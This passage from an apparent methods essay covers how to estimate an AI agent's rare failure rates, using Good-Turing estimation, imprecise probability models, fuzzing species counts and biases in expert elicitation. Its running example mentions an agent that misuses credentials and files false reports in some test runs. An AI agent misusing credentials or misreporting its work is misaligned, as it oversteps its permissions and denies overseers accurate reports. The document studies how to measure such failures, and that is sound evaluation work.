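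If a category has been observed a times, its lines enclose a − 1 slices that must belong to it. The slice on each side may also belong to it, so the range is (a − 1)/n to (a + 1)/n, as long as at least one other category has appeared. For red marbles, the range is 0 to 2/6. The lower limit is positive only once a category has been seen twice, which addresses the complaint about learning too much from one case.

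The agent's four failures now give different ranges depending on how the testers describe them:

| Description of the four failures | Coolen and Augustin's range | Imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of failure | 0.6% to 1.0% | 0.80% to 1.20% |
| Two kinds, seen three times and once | 0.4% to 1.0% | 0.80% to 1.20% |
| Four kinds, seen once each | 0% to 1.0% | 0.80% to 1.20% |

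The method breaks Walley's principle, and Coolen and Augustin say it should. In their view, a more detailed description spreads the same data over more categories, which leaves less information about each, so a wider range is reasonable. They compare this to adding parameters to a statistical model, which improves the fit but can weaken predictions. In slides on the same work, they replace Walley's principle with two weaker ones, both of which the table satisfies: ranges from different descriptions must overlap, and a finer description must never give a narrower range.

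This dependence is much milder than the one that produced 1.0% and 4.6% from the same record, since those two figures contradict each other, but it still gives the testers some room to choose their answer. Any two failures differ in some detail, so a developer could describe each one as unique and bring the lower limit to zero. The upper limit for the three named failure modes is 0.2% when all the variant's clean runs are in one category. It triples to 0.6% if the testers sort the clean runs into fast, slow and verbose, because the wheel then has three places where an unseen category could fit between two observed ones.

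Coolen and Augustin (2007), in *Multinomial nonparametric predictive inference with sub-categories*, remove part of this dependence. They keep each main category in one segment and place its subcategories inside that segment. In their example, three of nine observations are blue. The range for blue is 2/9 to 4/9, and it does not change when they divide blue into light, dark and other. If the company made "completed violation" a main category and the failure modes its subcategories, the agent's range would stay at 0.6% to 1.0% for any list of modes.

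The choice of level still matters for combinations of categories. The nine observations include one light blue and two dark blue, and the range for "light or dark blue" is 1/9 to 4/9. They also include one red and two yellow, but the range for "red or yellow" is 1/9 to 5/9. The upper limit is higher because red and yellow are main categories, so other observed colours can separate them on the wheel, which leaves room for an extra slice. The two blues have to stay together, and no observation of another blue separates them. Coolen and Augustin accept that Walley's principle fails here as well and count this as an advantage. Evaluators therefore need someone to decide, and justify, which categories are the main ones.

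### Other methods that ignore the categories

Walley's model is not the only one that satisfies his principle. De Cooman, De Bock and Diniz (2015), in *Coherent Predictive Inference under Exchangeability with Imprecise Probabilities*, prove that infinitely many methods are representation insensitive, and they describe several. All of them assume exchangeability, meaning that the order of the trials makes no difference. Applied to the agent and its variant, they give very different answers:

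| Representation-insensitive method | Four failures in 500 | No failures in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous: never learns | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| Sceptically cautious: expects only categories already seen | 0% to 100% | 0% |
| Imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 2 | 0.80% to 1.20% | 0% to 0.40% |
| Sceptical version of that model, s = 2 | 0.80% to 1.20% | 0% |
| Haldane | 0.80% | 0% |

None of these figures depends on the list of failure modes, but acting on some of them would be reckless. Three of the five methods treat the variant as certain not to fail on its next run. The vacuous method avoids that error but makes testing pointless. De Cooman, Miranda and Quaeghebeur had already concluded that a method which learns from data needs "some 'leap of faith'" beyond exchangeability and insensitivity to categories, and in Walley's model the choice of s is a large part of that extra assumption.

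Researchers had suspected that Walley's model might be the most cautious representation-insensitive method for a given lower probability of seeing the first outcome again. The conjecture also required a property called specificity, which means that if the analyst learns the next observation will fall in some smaller group of categories, earlier observations outside that group no longer affect the prediction. De Cooman and colleagues refuted the conjecture with a method that always gives the wider of two ranges, one from Walley's model and one from the sceptically cautious method. This method has all the required properties, and it gives the same 0% to 0.40% for the clean variant but 0% to 100% for the agent with four failures. To recover Walley's predictions for the next trial, they had to add a condition on how quickly an analyst becomes less surprised by an event after seeing it repeatedly.

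They also found that the model, as Walley and Bernard stated it, lacks the specificity property and that a larger s does not always give a more cautious answer. They correct both faults by allowing every total weight below s instead of fixing the total at s. Both versions give the same predictions for a single next trial, including all the agent's ranges here.

Haldane's prior gives the observed frequency as its estimate. De Cooman and colleagues show that it is the only representation-insensitive method that gives exact probabilities once testing has begun. Before testing, even this method has to start from a range of 0 to 1. The prior's density is proportional to 1 divided by the product of all the category probabilities, which has infinite total weight, so it is not a proper probability distribution.

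They also show that the improper prior is unnecessary, because infinitely many proper priors are consistent with the same predictions. But de Cooman, Miranda and Quaeghebeur had found that the predictions fit only someone who was certain in advance that all the trials would have the same result, without knowing which. That person would have given a record of four failures and 496 clean runs a probability of zero. Bayes' rule divides by that probability, so it places no constraint on what the person should believe after seeing the record. Quoting 0.80% as the observed frequency is harmless, but it is harder to defend using it as the probability for the next run on the ground that it does not depend on the categories.

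### How much invariance is possible

In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller ask a more general question, about any procedure that derives probabilities from stated information. They begin with an object we know nothing about and consider how probable it is that the object is colourful. If "colourful" is the only property in the language, symmetry suggests a probability of 1/2. The principle of maximum entropy, which chooses the most evenly spread probabilities that fit the information, gives the same answer.

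Now suppose the language has separate statements for red, blue and green, and "colourful" means that at least one of them is true. The three statements can be true or false in eight combinations, and the object is colourful in seven of them. Maximum entropy gives each combination a probability of 1/8, so the probability of "colourful" becomes 7/8. Likewise, an untested agent's estimated failure probability would be 7/8 if three kinds of failure could occur together in one run, but 3/4 if at most one could occur per run.

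The effect occurs even when we start with some information. In another of their examples, we know that half of all birds fly. If the language has "bird" and "flies" as separate properties, maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that something is a bird. If it has "bird" and "flying bird" instead, there are three possibilities: a flying bird, a bird that does not fly, and something else. Maximum entropy gives each a probability of 1/3, which is consistent with half of all birds flying, so the probability of a bird becomes 2/3.

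Halpern and Koller show that a search for a better procedure than maximum entropy would find little. They treat information as a set of constraints on probabilities. A procedure selects from the probability distributions that satisfy the constraints, and its conclusions are whatever is true in all the distributions it selects. The most cautious procedure selects every distribution, so its conclusions are only what the constraints logically entail. For the colourful object, the only conclusion is that the probability lies between 0 and 1.

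Their first definition of invariance requires that conclusions about one description not change when we add facts that merely link it to a second description. Every procedure that meets this requirement is essentially entailment. Their second, weaker definition requires only that conclusions stay the same under a legitimate translation from one description to another, such as from feet to metres. Some procedures that go beyond entailment meet it. But if the information is purely factual, meaning it states only that certain things are true and gives no other probabilities, a procedure that meets the second definition must again behave essentially like entailment.

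A fully invariant procedure also cannot assume that two statements are independent without information about how they are related, although this is a very common shortcut. Suppose that credential misuse has a probability of 0.6% per run and false reports have a probability of 0.2%. If the two are independent, the chance of both in one run is 0.0012%. Without that assumption, the two probabilities imply only that the chance is between 0% and 0.2%.

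These theorems do not show that the imprecise Dirichlet model is impossible or useless, because Halpern and Koller mostly address a different task. They distinguish drawing conclusions from a fixed set of statements about probabilities, which their results concern, from updating a prior on observations, which is what Walley's model does. Before the first run, both approaches give a range of 0 to 1. After that, the model can narrow its range because the analyst has added a particular set of priors, a value of s, and assumptions about how one run bears on the next.

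As a compromise, Halpern and Koller require less invariance. They argue that the choice of language carries information, and that some changes of language are more reasonable than others. We might accept replacing "colourful" with "red, blue or green", but we have no reason to expect the same conclusions after replacing "red" with "sparrow". The analyst chooses a class of acceptable redescriptions, and the procedure must be invariant only under those. Halpern and Koller construct a family of such procedures using relative entropy, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. One of these procedures assumes independence by default and is still invariant under a natural class of changes.

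Fixing a single prior's total weight on failure before testing involves the same kind of trade-off. The headline estimate then stays the same however the failure modes are split, but it can change if the definition of failure changes.

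## Allowing for kinds of failure not yet seen

The agent's testers looked for three kinds of completed violation and found two, but the agent may also be able to fail in ways that nobody listed. Walley's range can be calculated without a list of possible kinds, but, as Coolen and Augustin objected, it does not depend on how varied the recorded failures are. Four failures of four different kinds suggest that there are more kinds to find. Good-Turing estimation uses this variety to estimate the unseen mass, which is the total probability of all the categories that have not yet appeared.

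### Counting the categories seen once

The estimate is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of categories that appeared exactly once in n trials. This is the fraction of runs whose category would have been new to someone who had seen only the other runs. A run counts towards it only if no other run shares its category. The agent's one false report is the only such run among the 500, so the estimated unseen mass is 1/500, or 0.2%.

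The algebra is also short. A category with probability p appears exactly once in n independent trials with probability np(1−p)^(n−1), so the average value of f₁/n is

Σ p(1−p)^(n−1),

summed over all categories, seen and unseen. A category is still unseen after n trials with probability (1−p)^n, so the average unseen mass is Σ p(1−p)^n. The two expressions differ by a single factor of 1−p. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, but by no more than 1/n.

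The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it mostly to Alan Turing, who had developed it while working to break the Enigma code. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025), Turing had a simple demonstration of why the method works, but Good forgot the details and had to find another justification.

### The same four failures, three estimates

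The estimate depends on the categories because someone has to decide which failures are of the same kind. Suppose the agent's three credential failures involved a password, an access key and a session token. The testers could count these failures as one kind or three, or they could put all four violations in one category. In each case, the 496 other runs form a single category.

| Description of the four failures | Kinds seen once | Estimated unseen mass | 95% Poisson interval |
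|---|---|---|---|
| One kind | 0 | 0% | not needed |
| Two kinds, seen three times and once | 1 | 0.2% | 0.01% to 1.11% |
| Four kinds, seen once each | 4 | 0.8% | 0.22% to 2.05% |

These estimates do not contradict each other, because each uses a different set of categories. If the only categories are "completed violation" and "everything else", both have already appeared and the unseen mass is exactly zero. With finer categories, the unseen mass is the part of the failure rate that comes from new kinds of failure, so it should not be added to the observed 0.8%. About one in four future failures would be of a new kind under the middle description, and nearly all would be under the last.

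A company that reports the chance of a "new kind of failure" therefore has to define what counts as a kind, preferably before it reads the failed runs. One practical rule is to treat two failures as the same kind if the same fix would prevent both.

The intervals in the table come from a method that Chang and colleagues derived for samples in which few categories appear exactly once. They also describe an interval based on the normal distribution, for samples with many such categories. Their rule for choosing between the two performed well in their simulations. The four-kind description falls exactly on the threshold they used, where the rule selects the normal interval of 0.02% to 1.58%. The lower limit is therefore much less certain than the table suggests.

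For the clean variant, f₁ is zero and the Poisson interval runs from 0% to 0.74%. The one-sided version of the same limit is 0.6%, the bound we already had from 500 clean runs, so Good-Turing estimation adds no information when every run falls in one category.

Chang and colleagues' intervals are approximate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any set of category probabilities, provided the trials are independent. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is within

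1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n)

of the true unseen mass. For 500 runs and 95% confidence, that is about 23 percentage points either way, which is useless for an estimate of 0.2%. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 26 million runs.

Good's method also gives a probability for each category already seen, but these estimates are poor when the record is small. The probability of a category seen N times is proportional to N + 1, multiplied by the number of categories seen N + 1 times and divided by the number seen N times. The agent had 496 runs without a completed violation, and no category appeared 497 times, so the formula gives such runs a probability of zero. *Besting Good–Turing* (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025) explains that users have to smooth the counts and switch to observed frequencies for common categories, and it offers an alternative that avoids these choices. Its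 criticism applies to the probabilities of individual categories, not to f₁/n, which estimates the total probability of all unseen categories.

### Bugs as species

Ecologists have long used such methods to estimate how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies them to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs other software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each input corresponds to an animal caught in a survey, and what the software does with that input corresponds to the animal's species.

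In Böhme's main example, a fuzzer called AFL tested an image-processing library for twelve hours. It ran 63.6 million inputs, found 4,944 paths through the code, and caused no crashes. Böhme defined a species as a path together with whether the input crashed the program, so successful runs are divided into species as well as failures. AFL took 447 of the paths only once, so the estimated unseen mass was 447 in 63.6 million, or about seven in a million. Any crash would be a new species, so the chance of a crash on the next input can't exceed the unseen mass. For this reason, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends the estimate as an upper bound.

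This bound is loose, though. If the inputs are independent, 63.6 million runs without a crash give a direct 95% upper bound of about five in a hundred million, which is about 150 times lower. The species estimate is more useful for showing how quickly new behaviour is still appearing. It fell to eight in ten million after another twelve hours, which could help a tester decide when to stop.

The number of unseen species is harder to estimate than their total probability, since any number of very rare species can share a small probability. Böhme used a formula from the ecologist Anne Chao, which adds about f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of species found, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of species seen exactly once and exactly twice. After twelve hours it gave a total of about 6,370 paths. The estimate after a day, about 5,200, was too low, since AFL had found 5,392 paths by the end of a week. The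 formula cannot be applied to the agent's record, because no kind of failure appeared exactly twice.

In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) propose a check on such totals. The number of things a program can do does not depend on whether testers log its behaviour every 15 minutes or every hour, so an estimate that changes a lot with the interval is unreliable. They plan to apply the check to 32 real programs. An evaluator could do something similar by estimating the number of failure modes with an agent's runs grouped into batches of five, then of ten, and comparing the two estimates.

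### When one run contains several new things

In Böhme's example, each input belongs to one species. If testers count pieces of code instead of paths, a single input can reach many at once, and f₁/n can exceed 1. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an invented example in which the first run reaches 23 pieces of code. Each has been seen once in one run, so the estimate is 23.0, which can't be a probability. The hundredth run enters a rarely used part of the program, and the estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21.

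Their remedy is to count the runs that contain at least one thing seen in no other run. With this count, the hundredth run raises the estimate only from 0.02 to 0.03. In tests on eight real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of the standard method's. An agent evaluation needs the same correction if one run can contain several kinds of failure.

### Estimates for language models

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies the idea to arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays, which a model cannot work out from other knowledge. The share of training examples whose fact appears only once is an estimate of the probability that a new fact of the same type was absent from the training data. If it was absent, the model would have to guess or admit that it doesn't know. Deciding whether two examples are the same is fairly easy here, because it only requires checking whether they concern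 the same fact.

The decision is harder in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which estimates how many different answers a model could give to an open-ended prompt, such as a request for theorems. It counts answers as different only if they differ in meaning, so two wordings of one theorem are one species. According to the paper, the Good-Turing estimate has extremely high variance. In the agent's record, for example, reclassifying a single failure can move the estimate from 0.2% to 0%.

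Neither paper estimates the chance that an agent will misbehave in a new way. To estimate this, an evaluator would need a rule for deciding when two instances of misbehaviour are of the same kind, and misbehaviour has no property that settles this as a code path does for program runs or a birthday does for people.

### Blind spots in operating conditions

An evaluator can avoid classifying failures by classifying the conditions in which the system works. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, call these conditions states, and measure how much of a system's use falls in states with too little data. If P(x) is the probability of state x in use and N(x) is the number of times it appears in the data, the blind-spot mass at threshold τ is

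B(τ) = Σ P(x), summed over every state with N(x) < τ.

At τ = 1 this is the unseen mass. A higher τ also includes states that have appeared, but too rarely to trust the system in them.

Pal and colleagues partitioned the same data in three ways. The data are 1,533 five-second windows from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting the windows by activity alone gives 14 states, adding the tilt of the sensor gives 44, and adding the intensity of movement as well gives 78. The average number of windows per state falls from 110 to 35 to 20, and the blind-spot mass rises, although neither the data nor the system has changed.

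The rise follows from calculating the mass with plug-in probabilities, which replace P(x) with the observed share N(x)/n. Splitting a state can lower the count for a window's state but never raise it, so the mass can only rise or stay the same. Plug-in probabilities also give unseen states a probability of zero. Of the 252 combinations of 14 activities, six tilt bands and three intensity bands, 174 never appeared. Some of these may be physically impossible, but the calculation gives no weight to any of them. At τ = 1 it would always return zero, which defeats the purpose of using Good-Turing estimation.

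Using f₁/n instead would not fully solve the problem with these data. Each window overlaps the next by half, and people usually continue an activity for longer than five seconds. States therefore tend to appear several times in a row, so fewer are seen only once, which lowers the estimate of the unseen mass.

Pal and colleagues divided a second wearable dataset even more finely and found that 95% of the probability lay in states seen fewer than five times. They got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and they take the match as evidence of a general property of machine learning systems. The match is weak evidence, because the result depends heavily on how finely they divided each dataset. The second wearable dataset covers only 12 activities, with an average of 140 windows each, so dividing it by activity alone would leave very little of the probability in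 states seen fewer than five times.

A large blind-spot mass also does not mean a high failure rate. The overall rate is

(1 − B) × (failure rate in well-covered states) + B × (failure rate in the others).

If B is 95% and the two failure rates are 0.5% and 0.8%, the overall rate is still below 0.8%. Blind-spot mass shows where the evidence is thin, and Pal and colleagues sensibly use it to decide what data to collect next. They also suggest merging states to reduce it, which is reasonable if the system behaves the same way in the merged states but otherwise hides the lack of evidence.

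### Searching is not sampling

Testers looking for new failures rarely draw trials at random from a fixed distribution, as the estimates so far assume. Modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and generate variations on them, so the chance of finding a particular error rises as the search goes on. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk in this case. A tester who relies on them might need to continue for orders of magnitude longer before the risk actually falls to the estimated level.

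A similar problem arises when evaluators direct tests towards prompts that are likely to fail. A prompt can pass a few attempts and still be unsafe, so *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) presents a method that uses early results to predict which of the prompts that passed are most likely to fail, then uses the remaining attempts to retest them. This is a good way to find failures, but the failures it finds are not a random sample of those that users would meet.

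Red teams often log each kind of failure once and discard the repeats, which can also distort the estimate. If the agent's testers had done that, they would have recorded one credential failure and one false report, and the estimated unseen mass would have doubled to 0.4%. An evaluator who wants both to find new kinds of failure and to estimate the unseen mass should therefore test a random sample, count every failure in it, and keep the results separate from those of the search.

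Even a perfect random sample covers only the situations the testers drew it from. Böhme notes that the fuzzing estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer could generate. If the agent had no email account during the tests, the 500 runs provide no evidence of how often it would email a customer's files to the wrong address.

### Writing scenarios for unlisted harms

Some harms are too rare or too destructive to turn up in any test sample. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the list of possible AI catastrophes by imagining new ones. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has yet imagined. One team writes detailed scenarios, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each. Repeating the process moves events from the unimagined group to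 the imagined one.

Their model shows how much an analyst can underestimate expected costs by relying on history alone. Suppose an imagined catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion, so its expected cost is $10 million a year. If an analyst who does no organised speculation has a 0.3 probability of thinking of it, that analyst's estimate is on average $7 million a year too low.

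Writing down a new scenario changes the estimated failure rate but not the actual danger. An increase is justified if the earlier estimate left the event out, which effectively gave it a probability of zero, but not if the new scenario only restates an old one. For example, "the agent emails a customer's file to a stranger" and "the agent leaks personal data by email" overlap, so adding their probabilities counts some events twice. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that probabilities can be added only when the events don't overlap, but detailed scenarios make overlaps hard to spot.

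Detailed scenarios cause another difficulty. Their model for the process is a US government exercise that asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing radioactive caesium, set off at a named street corner in Atlanta at a stated hour. This detail helps insurers estimate the damage, but the probability of that exact attack is tiny and reveals little about the probability of a radiological attack somewhere. The exercise asked mainly about losses, so it offers little evidence that underwriters can estimate probabilities.

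Carpenter and colleagues also consider what happens if frightening stories inflate estimates. They argue that keeping the underwriters separate from the writers lets a sceptical group assign a low probability to an implausible scenario. In their model, this separation helps if the underwriters correct their estimates more strongly as the imagined disaster gets bigger. That is an assumption about the underwriters, and there may be no actual disasters to check it against.

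The process gives no probability for catastrophes that nobody has imagined, so the final estimate leaves them out. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have written many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what they have missed. An "all other causes" entry at least includes these catastrophes, although the wording of the list can affect the probability people assign to it. Good-Turing estimation cannot supply that probability, because invented scenarios are not random draws from future events, and a scenario that only one writer thought of cannot be counted as a catastrophe that happened once.

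When a harm is less destructive, the company can test an imagined scenario instead of only guessing how often it would occur. For example, it can give the agent a test account and a set of harmless files, and count how often the agent sends an email to the wrong person.

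## Asking experts for probabilities category by category

A company that needs a probability for a failure it cannot test for usually has to ask experts. Strigini describes the same problem with safety-critical software in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* (1996). The required failure rate can be too low for any practical test to demonstrate, which leaves judgement as the main or only evidence.

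Strigini doubts that experts deserve so much trust. People learn to make good intuitive estimates by seeing many similar cases and how each one turned out. Hardly anyone has watched enough systems to recognise one that fails less than once in a billion hours. Strigini is more willing to believe an expert who predicts that a system will miss its target, because experts have seen that happen.

Experts also tend to answer from a list of categories that someone else has written, and the list affects their answers.

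### A car that fails to start

The best-known demonstration is a 1978 experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, reported in *Fault Trees* (reprinted 2012). A fault tree is a diagram that divides a breakdown into its possible causes. Theirs was for a car that fails to start, and its branches included a weak battery, a defective fuel system and "all other problems". Different people saw different versions, with four to eight branches, and judged how much each branch contributed.

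People who saw the full tree put 7.8% of starting failures under "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to 46.8% to match the first group's answers. It rose only to 14.0%, and the second group assigned most of the omitted branches' probability to the remaining branches. Experienced garage mechanics overlooked omissions too.

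Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a cause more weight when it appeared as two branches of the tree instead of one. Adding detail without splitting branches had only small effects.

Both errors could affect an assessment of the software agent. If the list omits data leaks, experts may add too little to "any other violation", making the estimated failure rate too low. If the list splits unauthorised credentials into passwords, access keys and session tokens, the estimate may be too high.

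### Starting from equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest as an explanation that people start by giving every listed event the same probability, then adjust for what they know, but not by enough. An expert given a list of three failure modes and "no violation" would start at 25% for each, then lower the probabilities of the failure modes, but probably stop too soon. Giving each category the same pseudo-count in a formal prior has a similar effect.

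Fox and Clemen ran five studies. The first two showed partition dependence for separate events and for continuous quantities divided into ranges. In the third and fourth, people who knew more about the subject showed a smaller bias. In the fifth, leading experts in decision analysis, a field that often relies on asking people for probabilities, also showed the bias. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) describes earlier research that found it in options traders too. Knowledge of the subject therefore reduces the bias, but there may be nobody who knows much about a new kind of AI failure.

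Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich had already tested the idea in 2003 by changing only the wording of a question. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, so dividing the probability equally gives 1/2, while "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven, which gives 1/7. The event is the same, and neither wording includes a possibility that the other leaves out.

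*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) summarises the original results. When the wording suggested a longer list of n possibilities, 49% of participants answered exactly 1/n, compared with 19% when it suggested two. In another study, participants read part of a job candidate's recommendation letter and judged the candidate's chance of success. The median answer was 40% with the two-way wording and 23% with the longer list, so the effect persisted even when people had some evidence. A third study asked about a group containing more than half of the possibilities. There the longer list raised the average answer from 61% to 72%, so such wording does not always lower estimates.

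The original groups had only 20 to 74 people each. Ding and Feldman repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans and found the effect in most scenarios, but not consistently in one probability question or in a study of bets. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, notes that seven of the effects were in the original direction but smaller, and only one was consistent with its original size. The bias is probably real, but it is smaller than the early studies reported.

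Even a weak pull towards equal shares can greatly distort a small probability. Clemen and Ulu, in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008), model a judgement as a weighted sum of the person's underlying support for an event and an equal-shares term. In a simple version, with weight λ on equal shares, the stated failure probability is

λ × (share of listed categories that are failures) + (1 − λ) × (underlying belief).

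Suppose an expert's underlying belief is that 1% of runs fail, and the list has one category for clean runs.

| Failure modes listed | Equal share for failure | Stated probability, λ = 1% | Stated probability, λ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.5% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 75% | 1.7% | 8.4% |
| 20 | 95% | 1.9% | 10.4% |

With λ at 10%, the expert overstates the failure rate nearly sixfold even when all failures are in one category. Splitting them into twenty modes nearly doubles the estimate.

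### Naming the parts of an event

*Support Theory* (1994), an older explanation by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, puts more emphasis on memory and attention. It proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Replacing a general description with a list of specific possibilities, called unpacking, usually raises the judged probability. For example, "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" seems more likely than "death from an accident", although the two mean the same thing.

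Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this by giving 59 junior doctors at Stanford University the case of a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. The researchers told all the doctors that the patient had only one condition and that their probabilities should add up to 100%.

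Doctors who saw the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. Those who saw the long list gave the same possibilities a total of 69%, and the probability for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that the longer list reminded doctors of diseases they had overlooked or made those diseases more prominent.

A tendency to give each possibility an equal share could also explain much of this result. An equal share is 33% on the short list and 17% on the long one, very close to the two figures for gastroenteritis. Ectopic pregnancy fits less well, at only about 19% on the short list, but the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The questions about Sunday are better evidence for equal shares because they change the apparent number of possibilities without reminding anyone of a forgotten one. Fox and Clemen argue that memory, ambiguous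 categories and guesses about what the researcher wants cannot fully explain partition dependence.

A second medical case shows what happens when each expert judges only one category. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 experienced doctors at Tel Aviv University about a 67-year-old man who had had a heart attack. Each doctor judged one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
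| Dying during this admission | 14% |
| Surviving the admission but dying within a year | 26% |
| Living for one to ten years | 55% |
| Surviving for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

All four averages were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. With only two outcomes, the total no longer exceeded 100%. Half of a group of 149 medical students judged the chance that the man would survive his stay in hospital, and the others judged the chance that he would die there. Their averages, 78% and 21%, added up to 99%, so people do not simply overestimate whatever they are asked about.

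The way a case is described can also change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with fever and headache to another group of students. When the case notes listed sinusitis as one possible diagnosis, 20% of the students ordered a brain scan. When the notes also listed four more serious conditions, 32% did, although the symptoms were identical.

Neither explanation settles which list leads experts to the better answer. The doctors' disagreement about the abdominal pain shows that at least one group was wrong, but not which one.

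### Tasks, occupations and the date of full automation

Wording has had an especially large effect in surveys of AI researchers. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. A 2022 survey had given 2060 and 2164.

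The forecasts have every occupation becoming automatable 69 years after every task does, even though an occupation consists of tasks. Thinking about whole jobs may bring to mind obstacles that a general reference to tasks does not. But the surveys do not isolate the effect of the categories, because respondents who were asked about all occupations had first given dates for several particular jobs.

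These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest because AI has changed so much since 2023, and they concern when a capability will arrive, not how often a system will fail. But they do show that the wording of a question can greatly change even AI experts' answers.

### Language models as forecasters

An evaluator could instead ask a language model for the probabilities. A model can answer many versions of a question in separate sessions, without access to its earlier answers, so its consistency is easier to check than a person's.

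*Latent Coherence* (2026) describes such a check on leading models. The researchers ask a model directly for the probability of an event, then separately for the probability of each possible background condition and of the event under each condition. Suppose a model's direct estimate is that an agent fails in 4% of runs. Its separate estimates are that half the runs involve servers, that 3% of those fail, and that 1% of the others do. Together, the separate estimates imply a failure rate of 2%, half the direct estimate. The researchers measure the gap in log-odds, here about 0.7.

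One possible cause is that the probabilities of the background conditions do not add up to 100%. But rescaling them to add up to 100% reduced the average gap by at most about a quarter, and barely changed which models were most consistent. The main measure treats any probability below 1% as 1%, so it cannot detect a disagreement between estimates of, say, 0.1% and 0.8%, which would matter a great deal for a failure rate.

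*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test using stock returns. A model sees sixty days of returns, sorted into four ranges, and gives the probability that a future return will fall in a stated range. In one version it also sees how often each range has occurred. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, and a trader can lead anyone with inconsistent probabilities into one. Suppose an expert gives a 1.0% chance of any completed violation by the agent, but gives its three failure modes 0.6%, 0.4% and 0.4%. The trader could sell the expert a $1,000 bet on each mode, for $14 in total, then pay the expert $10 for a bet that pays $1,000 if any violation occurs. The payouts always cancel, so the trader keeps $4.

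This kind of test works before the outcome is known, and the researchers also apply it to returns several years in the future. An evaluator could use it on forecasts of AI disasters that have never happened. It can show that a set of forecasts is inconsistent, but forecasts that pass may still be inaccurate.

The closest test of regrouping used models that choose between options after looking at images. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) compares the probability a model gives to a merged option with the sum of the probabilities it had given to the separate options. For a model with 0.85 billion parameters, the average inconsistency between the original and regrouped questions was about 15 on the paper's scale. Ordinary training on the task raised it to about 19, while training that included regrouped questions lowered it to about 10. Training with regrouped questions also did better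 among answers of similar confidence, so greater certainty alone does not explain the improvement. Such training might help a forecasting model, though choosing between options after looking at an image is very different from predicting rare failures.

### Asking for the total before the parts

Human experts are harder to retrain, but evaluators can change how they question them. In *How many alternatives?* (2009), Michael Smithson surveys ways of dealing with partition dependence, including letting the decision-maker's preferences determine the partition. If a company will withhold the agent whenever completed violations are too common, whatever their kind, it should first ask experts about completed violations as a whole.

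The evaluator can then ask how the failures divide: "If a run ends in a violation, how likely is it to involve credentials?" The list of categories can then distort only the split between failure modes, not the total, as when an analyst first fixes a prior's total weight on failure.

Asking for the total first does not make the total accurate. An expert answering a yes-or-no question still starts from an equal share of 1/2, which is why the expert in the earlier example stated 5.9% while believing 1%. The medical students' answers added up to almost exactly 100%, but that does not show that 21% was a good estimate of the patient's risk of dying. Giving the expert a different starting point, such as the failure rate of an earlier version of the agent, would help.

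The evaluator also has to decide whether to show experts the list of failure modes before asking for the total. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking up broad categories and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail, because people neglect whatever a list leaves out. This is compatible with asking for the total first, since an expert can read the whole list as a reminder and then give one probability for all of it. The list may still push that probability up, so it is worth asking some experts without showing it to them.

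### Comparing answers from different lists

Asking for probabilities with a second list of failure categories shows how much the answers depend on the first list. The two lists should preferably go to different experts, because someone who has just answered one may carry those answers over to the other. Clemen's 2016 paper on partition dependence and carryover biases in probability surveys uses a model to estimate and correct both.

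The equal-shares formula shows how a correction could work. Suppose one group of experts has a single failure category and gives an average of 5.9%, while a similar group has twenty failure modes and gives a total of 10.4%. The equal share for failure is 50% on the first list and 95.2% on the second. If the groups have the same underlying belief and the same λ, then λ is the difference between their answers divided by the difference between the equal shares:

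(10.4 − 5.9) ÷ (95.2 − 50) ≈ 10%.

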